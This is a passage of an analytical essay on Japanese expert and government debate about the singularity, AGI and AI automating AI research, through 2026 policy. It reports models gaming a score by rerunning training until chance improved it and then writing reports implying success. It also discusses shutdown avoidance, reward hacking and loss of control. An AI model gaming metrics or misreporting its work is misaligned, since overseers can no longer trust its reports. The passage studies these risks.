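In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder task. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. When the techniques were compared at equal training time, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that seemed to know the paper did better but still fell short, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty. The test covered a single technique, and Owen and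 Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast.

A team that included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University had similar results with whole research projects. Nature Portfolio (2026), in an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that the team gave a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two human papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The researchers who wrote those papers scored its work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The system ran hundreds of experiments competently, but it settled on hypotheses too early, did not backtrack when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently.

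Matsuo was right to separate intelligence from the ability to redesign it. In 2026 a model can choose experiments more efficiently than experts, yet slightly older models fail to invent a method as good as a recent human one. His stronger claim, that it is hard to imagine computers creating something better than themselves, is difficult to defend now that AI companies use AI for a large part of the work of building better AI.

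### Intelligence without a life of its own

Matsuo had another reason for thinking a machine takeover unrealistic, which he summed up as "human = intelligence + life". Intelligence is the ability to solve a problem once somebody has set the goal. Living things have goals of their own, such as preserving themselves, reproducing and protecting their companions, because those without such goals died out. Better technology makes machines more intelligent without making them alive. He expected any survival drive that engineers built in to be shallow and weak. He concluded that AI is by nature a "subsystem" of human society, and told NIRA in 2015 that people would use it as a tool and never the other way round. In 2017 he still thought only people could set goals, judge values and bear responsibility.

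This argument is a good answer to *The Terminator*, where machines hate people although no engineer would have given them a reason to, but it does not address the worry that a machine may pursue a human goal in a harmful way. A system with a long task has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without an evolved fear of death, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. Owen and Bye saw a minor case of harmful pursuit. Both of their models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that implied success. The models' instructions to improve a score were enough to produce this behavior.

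Recursive self-improvement does not depend on a will to live either, since companies supply the goal of building better AI. Matsuo did take human misuse seriously, warning the study group that armies could use very high intelligence and that a single company could monopolise it.

### Nishigaki's closed and open systems

Nishigaki thinks the difference between living things and machines is more fundamental than a difference in goals. He has followed AI since the 1980s, according to Hitachi's introduction to an interview with him. His 2018 book AI原論 ("Principles of AI") is subtitled "The Rule of God and Human Freedom". Yamamoto reviews it chapter by chapter in *Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*.

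Nishigaki starts from autopoiesis, the self-production of a living system. A cell, for example, makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. To survive, a living thing picks out what matters to it and builds a world of meaning from the inside. It also changes its own rules of behaviour to suit its environment, and the way it changes them changes as well. No outside observer can fully predict this, so Nishigaki calls living things closed, autonomous systems.

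A computer, by contrast, is an open system that others control. People write its rules and can inspect them. Even a program that learns changes its behaviour by a procedure its designers gave it. It works out its answers from probabilities in past data, while a living thing must act in the present, sometimes in a situation that has never occurred before. Nishigaki concludes that a computer has no will of its own and cannot bear responsibility. He fears that companies and officials will blame AI for decisions that people made, or present its output as a kind of oracle.

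He applies this to the network that recognised cats. In his view, it had sorted pictures in a way that happened to match a human concept, without acquiring the concept. Japanese supermarkets sell farmed yellowtail as *hamachi* and wild yellowtail as *buri*, a distinction not based on looks. The example is a good argument against a system that learns only from pictures, but a weaker one against a language model, which can learn from text how fishmongers use the two words.

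The claim that people can inspect a computer's rules is also open to dispute, because engineers cannot predict in detail what a large network will do. Nishigaki accepts that prediction is difficult in practice but says it is possible in principle. Someone who shares Matsuo's view of the brain as electrical signals and chemical changes could say that people are predictable in principle too. Nishigaki would answer that brain science describes the mind from outside and captures only one side of it. The two men disagree about whether a complete description from outside would leave anything out, and no test of a machine's performance can settle that.

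Much of the forecast could still come true even if Nishigaki is right about minds. A singularity, meaning runaway technical progress, requires machines that can do research, whether or not anything has meaning for them. A new drug or a faster chip works equally well if its designer had no inner life. Nishigaki's argument does count against claims about machine consciousness, such as Matsuda's belief that AI will become conscious in 2029, and against Kurzweil's hope that people will continue their lives as software. If a mind exists only from within a self-producing body, even a perfect copy of a brain's structure would be only a record of the person.

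Nishigaki also objects to Kurzweil's plan to reach superhuman intelligence by copying the human brain, arguing that because the brain is imperfect, a copy cannot lead to absolute knowledge. But the plan does not require absolute knowledge, because a copy that ran faster, remembered more and could exchange ideas with thousands of others might outperform any person even if it still made mistakes.

Nishigaki then attributes the singularity's appeal in the West to monotheism. In his account of monotheism, a single God creates the universe according to a rational plan, chosen people interpret the plan, and history leads to salvation. He sees the same pattern in the belief that brilliant engineers will lead humanity beyond its limits, and he calls the singularity a "new mystical story" for people whom the economy has left behind. As partial support, he cites the Jewish ancestry of Kurzweil and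 many other leading computer scientists, but their ancestry doesn't show where their ideas came from. The resemblance to monotheism may help explain the forecast's appeal, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, and the forecast has also appealed to many people in Japan, where few are Christians.

Nishigaki thinks engineers should instead aim to build "intelligence amplifiers", machines that strengthen human abilities. Matsuda uses almost the same term for the years up to 2029, but he sees amplification as a stage on the way to conscious machines.

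### A machine sits the entrance exam

Arai put the question of understanding to a practical test. Around 2011, at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, she began the Todai Robot Project to build a machine that could pass the entrance examination of the University of Tokyo, commonly called Todai. In *Japan*, an article for *Fortune*, Fitzpatrick (2013) explains that candidates must first do very well in a national multiple-choice test, which half a million people take each year, and then write long answers in the university's own examination. In 2013 Arai's system got about half of the multiple-choice answers right. She predicted that software would easily pass the national test by 2016 and compete with Todai students within ten years.

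An entrance examination has advantages as a test of AI because it is designed for people, covers many subjects, and provides plenty of human results for comparison. Arai told NIRA that by mid-2015 the system had taken mock examinations over two years and reached a deviation score of about 50 in each subject. Japanese schools use this scale to rank pupils, with 50 as the average and ten points for each standard deviation. The system did best in subjects that reward memory, such as history. With a good choice of subjects, it had an 80 percent chance of admission to 80 percent of private universities.

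Arai mainly wanted to know what this meant for office workers. She had expected the system to score 53, ahead of about 62 percent of candidates if scores follow the usual bell curve. She thought machines at that level might replace only about three in ten white-collar jobs, but that a score near 60, ahead of about 84 percent of candidates, would mean a different society.

She did not think a higher score would bring machines closer to surpassing human judgement. She compared deep learning to principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises data by finding the directions in which they vary most, and said it could not arrive at meaning. The comparison is exact for the simplest autoencoder, which has one middle layer and does only linear calculations. Networks with many layers and non-linear steps can represent far more complicated patterns, so they do not necessarily share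 the limits of principal component analysis.

The mock exam scores cannot settle the matter either, because one would expect an average result both from a machine that will never understand and from one that is still improving. If Arai would not accept even a top score as a sign of understanding, then the exam measures which tasks a machine can do, and her belief about meaning depends on her account of how deep learning works.

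Her claim about judgement is easier to check. The models Jaffe and Sherburn tested had to read a problem in ordinary language, decide what to try and interpret the results, and the best of them did this more efficiently than the strongest human attempts. This was a narrow kind of judgement, with a clear score to aim at, but Arai had not expected machines to surpass people's rational judgement at all. Her concern about reliability has held up better. In 2013 she told Fitzpatrick that machine learning would always be wrong about a fifth of the time, in ways people could not explain. The fraction was a guess, but thirteen years later Owen and Bye still had to check every result from their models.

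## What the AI societies and the government put on record

Matsuo also worked on documents for JSAI, the communications ministry (MIC) and the Cabinet Office, and Arai joined him on the Cabinet Office's panel. These documents record what groups of experts agreed on at the time and what they wanted the government to do about it, but they cannot settle whether a singularity will happen. Because a few people sat on several committees, similar conclusions in different documents are not independent evidence.

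### Two answers in one special issue

IPSJ called its January 2015 special issue "The Future of Humankind and ICT: 30 Years to the Singularity?" (ICT is information and communication technology). The first half consists of explanatory articles, and the second of opinions from AI researchers, philosophers and science-fiction writers. Tsukamoto, the editor, complained that Western governments and companies were spending large sums on the singularity, while Japan had hardly any budget for it and the government had left it out of its long-term science strategy. He gave no figures, and much of the Western money presumably went to AI research in general. He wanted IPSJ's members to start a much wider debate.

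Hiroguchi, the Ricoh Japan consultant, wrote in the same issue that there was "no room for debate" (議論の余地はない) about whether the singularity would come, because America and Europe were racing towards it. Their efforts don't show that it can be achieved, since governments have also pursued fusion power for decades. He compared Japan with India, which in his account lost the industrial revolution to Britain and then trailed it for nearly 300 years. He argued that the singularity would be humanity's last revolution, so a country that lost this race would get no second chance. He therefore put contributing to the singularity above every other priority, whatever the state of Japanese society or of a company's profits.

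Hiroguchi also wrote that the computers of 2015 could solve a problem only if a programmer had first given them a method. He suggested that a superintelligence could find the method itself, so it might work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, or a theory that unites gravity with quantum physics.

Gunji Pegio Yukio of Waseda University ended his contribution by predicting the opposite, that nothing would change. He argued that a machine can outdo people, or take something from them, only where the two can be compared on a single scale. Such a scale exists for the board game shogi but not for the taste of saury, a popular autumn fish, because two people who eat it have different sensations and neither is better. Gunji would still want to eat his own saury even if a computer could taste it.

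He supported this with an argument about the brain. In Bayesian inference, a reasoner starts with some hypotheses and uses data to update how probable each one is. Gunji compares the reasoner to a climber who can feel only the slope underfoot and always walks uphill, and so may stop on one of a mountain's lower peaks. The Italian physicist F. T. Arecchi thinks the brain avoids getting stuck by "inverse" Bayesian inference, working back from a conclusion to new starting hypotheses, and that this requires quantum effects because no algorithm can do it. Gunji thinks a program could manage something similar by switching to a different description of the data. But many such descriptions are possible, so the program would be only one model of judgement among many and could never replace a particular person's judgement.

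This is a reason to doubt Kurzweil's hope that people could live on as software, but it has less bearing on work or science. An employer can compare a clerk and a program on a single scale, cost, and a proof is valid whether a person or a machine finds it. Gunji expects machine intelligence to intrude on human society, but thinks living things are used to intrusions. He and Hiroguchi disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Hiroguchi predicts a change in industry, while Gunji denies a change in what it is to be a person.

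### An ethics code for people

JSAI set up an ethics committee in 2014. According to the minutes of its second meeting, on 9 February 2015, members were divided over whether a singularity would happen. Some saw no prospect of building a machine that could truly design itself, for instance within ten years. Others thought self-design did not matter, because the threat was a superintelligence that nobody could understand or control. All the members accepted that a singularity was possible within a hundred years. Neither time frame answered the public's question about 2045, which was then thirty years away.

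On 1 June 2015 the committee held a public session in a full lecture hall at JSAI's annual conference in Hakodate. The panel spent much of its time on employment and regulation, according to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's *第3回 人工知能学会 倫理委員会* (2016) ("Third Meeting of the JSAI Ethics Committee"). Nearly all the panellists thought that the mix of occupations would change but occupations would not disappear, and that people would find it harder to keep their skills up to date. They disagreed on regulation. JSAI's president, Matsubara, and the committee member Takeda Hideaki thought AI should not, or could not, be regulated. Yamakawa favoured some limits on its use. Shiono Makoto, a management consultant, warned that regulators might keep AI for themselves and deny it to everyone else.

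Takeda concentrated on people because he expected no AI to design itself for about twenty years. Until then, every AI would have a human designer, whose ethics the committee ought to consider. His forecast runs to 2035 and still held in June 2026, when Anthropic said that no AI had yet designed its successor without human help. But his argument weakens as AI companies hand more of the design work to AI.

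The committee published a joint position, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues), in JSAI's journal in September 2016. Nine members signed it as an opinion they more or less shared. They give Kurzweil's date of around 2045 and say the common fear in books on the subject is of an intelligence that rewrites itself and escapes human control. They reply that specialists have found no workable way to build an AI that improves by modifying itself. Nearly all the experts on the committee rejected the idea that AI itself poses a risk.

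The committee reported similar impatience abroad. Toby Walsh, who edited a leading AI journal, gave a talk entitled "Singularity may never be near", and Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared such worries to fearing overpopulation on Mars. These examples show what prominent researchers thought in 2015 and 2016, but they add little evidence about the future. The committee admitted this, noting that nobody can prove such a risk does not exist, that experts have misjudged technology before, and that somebody therefore needs to take the risk seriously.

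The committee was more willing to accept that an AI could cause unintended harm because its designers specified its goal badly. It cited work by Dario Amodei and others at Google on systems that damage their surroundings while pursuing a goal, or find a way to score well without doing what the designer wanted. Specialists found these cases convincing. The "risk from AI itself" that the committee rejected was that an AI would improve itself beyond human control.

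The committee considered people's misuse of AI more realistic and more urgent. In July 2016, police in Dallas had killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. The committee conceded that the robot was hardly AI, but the case raised the question of what machines people would use to kill. Another danger was that people easily become attached to a machine that talks, and a company could exploit this to sell them things or make them fall in love. A television documentary that May had shown a Chinese man in love with the chatbot Xiaoice.

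The committee's remedy was a code of ethics for researchers, which it had published in draft on 6 June 2016. The draft's ten articles cover contribution to humanity, honest conduct, fairness, constant self-improvement, verification and warning, public education, obedience to the law, respect for others, respect for privacy, and accountability. None of them depends on a singularity occurring. JSAI adopted the final version, with nine articles, in February 2017. The last article, which was added after the draft, requires AI itself to follow the guidelines if it is to become a member of society or something similar. Most of the committee's experts did not expect to see that kind of AI soon.

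JSAI's journal later ran the lecture series "Singularity and AI", in which Nakashima denied in 2018 that any singular point would come. Another committee member, Kurihara Satoshi of Keio University, returned to people's fears in 2021 with *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("The Truth about Fears of AI, and Coexistence between People and AI"), in a journal published by MIC. The paper mentions neither the singularity nor 2045. Kurihara calls the AI of the time a tool, not far removed from a pocket calculator, and says that people who lose their jobs lose them to other people using AI.

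Tools can still do unexpected harm when many of them operate at once. Kurihara's example is the "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices. Suppose many trading programs sell when prices fall quickly, and a few also sell when words such as "terrorism" flood social media. If those few sell and prices drop quickly, the others sell too. Each program has done what its programmer intended. He worries about the same effect among armed drones, and mentions a Chinese company's 2018 demonstration of 119 of them flying as a swarm. This danger falls outside the committee's 2016 categories because it requires neither a self-improving AI nor a person with bad intentions.

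Kurihara expected the next generation of AI to be autonomous, choosing its own actions to reach a goal. He warned that such a system must never rewrite that goal. He also thought that people could no longer check software this complex, since no engineer understands all of a modern operating system, and that in practice AI would have to monitor AI. That leaves less room for human control than the 2017 code assumes.

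### Ministries look thirty years ahead

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) study group that Matsuo addressed in February 2015 published its report that June, *インテリジェント化が加速する ICT の未来像に関する研究会 報告書 2015* ("Report 2015 of the Study Group on the Future of Increasingly Intelligent ICT"). The group looked about thirty years ahead, to 2045, and called it a coincidence that this matched Kurzweil's date. The report has a short chapter on the singularity, and the ministry's English summary, *Study Group concerning the Vision of the Future Society*, lists "Singularity" among its keywords.

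The group asked whether anyone could build an AI that completely surpasses human intelligence, when this might happen, and whether such an AI could reproduce itself. Most members thought that by 2045 AI would be better than people at some things but not match them "within a framework that presupposes human embodiment and sociality". A minority thought that copying the brain in software might produce a superior intelligence. The group concluded that AI could surpass humans over a longer period. It also thought that a very advanced AI program might be able to reproduce itself.

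The runaway progress that Tsukamoto calls the singularity could begin before 2045 without contradicting the group's verdict, because the verdict's condition concerns bodies and social life, and a program that designs better programs needs no body. The group also called it "certain" that an artificial intelligence with advanced powers of cognition, judgement and creation, possibly comparable to a human's, would exist in the near future. It considered this more important than whether a singularity occurred, and wanted policymakers to assume that such an intelligence would exist.

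The group gave the government and researchers five tasks:

- principles for research and development, including final human control over what an artificial intelligence does
- rules on ethics and law, such as who is liable for an accident and whether anyone may build a machine with a mind
- a new approach to privacy
- changes to education, work and perhaps the distribution of wealth
- studies of AI's effects and risks, including the risk that an AI runs out of control

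The second half of its report is about competitiveness. The group thought that a wrong approach could do the Japanese economy irreparable damage, and urged companies to form alliances, share data across borders and compete for world markets. Even in the chapter on ethics, it warned that an overly cautious country would gain less experience and fall behind others in writing the rules.

MIC took up the recommended studies in February 2016 by creating a conference on "AI networking", chaired by Sudō Osamu of the University of Tokyo. A footnote in the conference's interim report of April 2016 contrasts Kurzweil's date of 2045 with the study group's more sceptical view. The members otherwise left the question aside. They rejected the fear that AI would defeat and rule people, arguing that people still design the AI and make the rules of the game. They hoped that readers thirty years later, when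 some expected the singularity, would find their work worthwhile.

Researchers also estimated what networks of AI systems would add to the Japanese economy by 2045. They asked at least five specialists in each sector and averaged the answers, which gave 68 trillion yen of extra annual GDP, or roughly an eighth of the whole economy of 2016. Individual answers implied gains of between 23 and 111 trillion yen. MIC kept 2045 as a planning horizon but left out the singularity, adding the gain to a baseline in which the economy grows by around 1.5 percent a year until then. That baseline is incompatible with Kurzweil's prediction that machines would by 2045 be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

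The conference's June 2016 final report covers employment, risk scenarios for robots, and principles for research. By then the Cabinet had adopted a new five-year science plan. A passage from the plan, reproduced in Cabinet Office slides of November 2016, lists AI with genetic testing and regenerative medicine as fields in which society faces ethical and legal decisions, and includes a request for the state and learned societies to write guidelines where necessary. Tsukamoto's complaint that the government was ignoring AI's future was out of date within fifteen months, although the passage concerns the ethics of new technology and not a singularity.

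In May 2016 the Cabinet Office formed its own panel on AI and human society. Its members included Matsuo, Arai, the economist Wakatabe Masazumi and Ema Arisa, who had co-signed JSAI's joint position. The panel completed its report on 24 March 2017. The report includes a two-page box titled "Will AI surpass humans?", which the panel marked as reference material and placed outside the numbered chapters. The main analysis starts from examples in transport, manufacturing, personal services and conversation, and sorts the issues into ethics, law, the economy, education, society and research.

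Extracts from the panel's discussions include practical questions, such as how far companies should be allowed to sell romance with an AI, whether an AI must always identify itself as one, and whom a self-driving car should save when it cannot save everyone. The panel also discussed loss of control, and University Journal Online, a higher-education news site, reported that it told researchers to take care that AI did not get out of hand.

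### Inoue's forecast of mass unemployment

A forecast of AGI could have changed policy on employment more than on any other subject. Inoue's 2016 book, 人工知能と経済の未来 ("Artificial Intelligence and the Future of the Economy"), is subtitled "The Great Employment Collapse of 2030". Earlier machines did particular tasks, so workers who lost their jobs could move to others. Inoue argued that AGI, which he expected around 2030, could do those other jobs too. In his scenario, only a tenth of the population might still be working by about 2045, mostly in creative work, management and personal care. He proposed a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone.

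JSAI's ethics committee mentioned Inoue's proposal in 2016, but also cited Wakatabe for the view, common among economists, that technology does not raise unemployment. Matsuo and colleagues preferred an analysis by the consultancy McKinsey, in which machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations. When Japanese railways installed automatic ticket gates, for example, station staff stopped punching tickets and did other work. But the comparison holds only while people can do other work better or more cheaply than machines, which would no longer be true with an AGI that could do nearly everything. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether and when AGI will arrive, and only partly about economics.

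The MIC study group could not say whether AI would create more jobs than it replaced, or whether the gains or the losses would come first. It pointed out that Japan's shrinking workforce might need AI's help. MIC continued to consult Inoue, who gave the ministry a presentation in 2026 about work in 2050.

### From the singularity to "AI creating AI"

Kurzweil's forecast only partly influenced the government, judged by whether the government asked for something it would not otherwise have wanted. A mention of the singularity in an official document is weaker evidence of influence. The forecast helped to put superintelligence on MIC's agenda in 2015, and the study group's proposals on loss of control and machines with minds would have made less sense without it. Liability, privacy, retraining and competitiveness would have needed attention in any case.

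Later strategies concentrated on those practical matters. According to CSIS (2025), an American policy institute, Japan issued its first national AI technology strategy in 2017, a second in 2019 that stressed skilled workers and research, and a revision in 2022 that shifted the emphasis to using AI. People continued to discuss the singularity. At a round table held by the Japan Economic Foundation in or after 2024, the moderator first asked the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, an official of the economy ministry and Matsuo about it. In March 2025 the computer scientist Maruyama Hiroshi gave engineers a talk called "A Society with Superintelligence", using Kurzweil's account of cosmic history in six stages, from the laws of physics to a universe that wakes up.

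The government was concerned at that time that Japan had fallen behind. The Cabinet Office had set up a group to study AI legislation in 2024, and the group's interim report cites both the growing risks of AI and Japan's slow development and use of it. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in 2025. The Act defines AI-related technology as technology that artificially replaces human abilities of cognition, reasoning and judgement. The definition does not require human-level ability, so it covers a translation program as well as a superintelligence.

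The Act requires a national plan, and the Cabinet adopted the first one on 23 December 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) has the slogan "Japan Rebooted" and aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It is meant to solve the problems of a falling population, low investment and stagnant wages.

AGI does appear in the proposals of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party of Japan. The party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (April 2026) opens with the arrival of "agentic" AI, which plans and carries out a task without step-by-step instructions. To stress the importance of this change, the paper quotes an interview with Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whom it introduces as the person who coined the term AGI. Legg said that this was "only the beginning of an enormous transformation". The passage supports acting urgently but does not set out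 a policy for AGI.

The Cabinet Office revised its plan after only six months because the technology had changed so much. The two chapters of *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) that set out its thinking and principles do not mention the singularity, 2045 or AGI, but they do state that "AI creating AI" has become possible through AI that writes computer code. Ten years earlier, JSAI's committee had known of no workable way to build an AI that improves itself. AI that writes code for other AI still needs people, but it is the first link in Matsuo's chain of successors.

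The Cabinet Office lists this ability alongside AI's "eyes and ears" and its use in robots, and treats all of them as reasons for Japan to adopt AI faster. It says the gap between Japan and other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. It wants every organisation to rethink its work around AI, starting with 180,000 government employees who already use a shared system. It names unclear responsibility, lost jobs, wider inequality and automated cyberattacks as risks of agentic AI. It also promises to strengthen "people skills and humanness" such as judgement and creativity. MIC's study group chose largely the same subjects in 2015, when most of its members did not expect AI to match people within thirty years.
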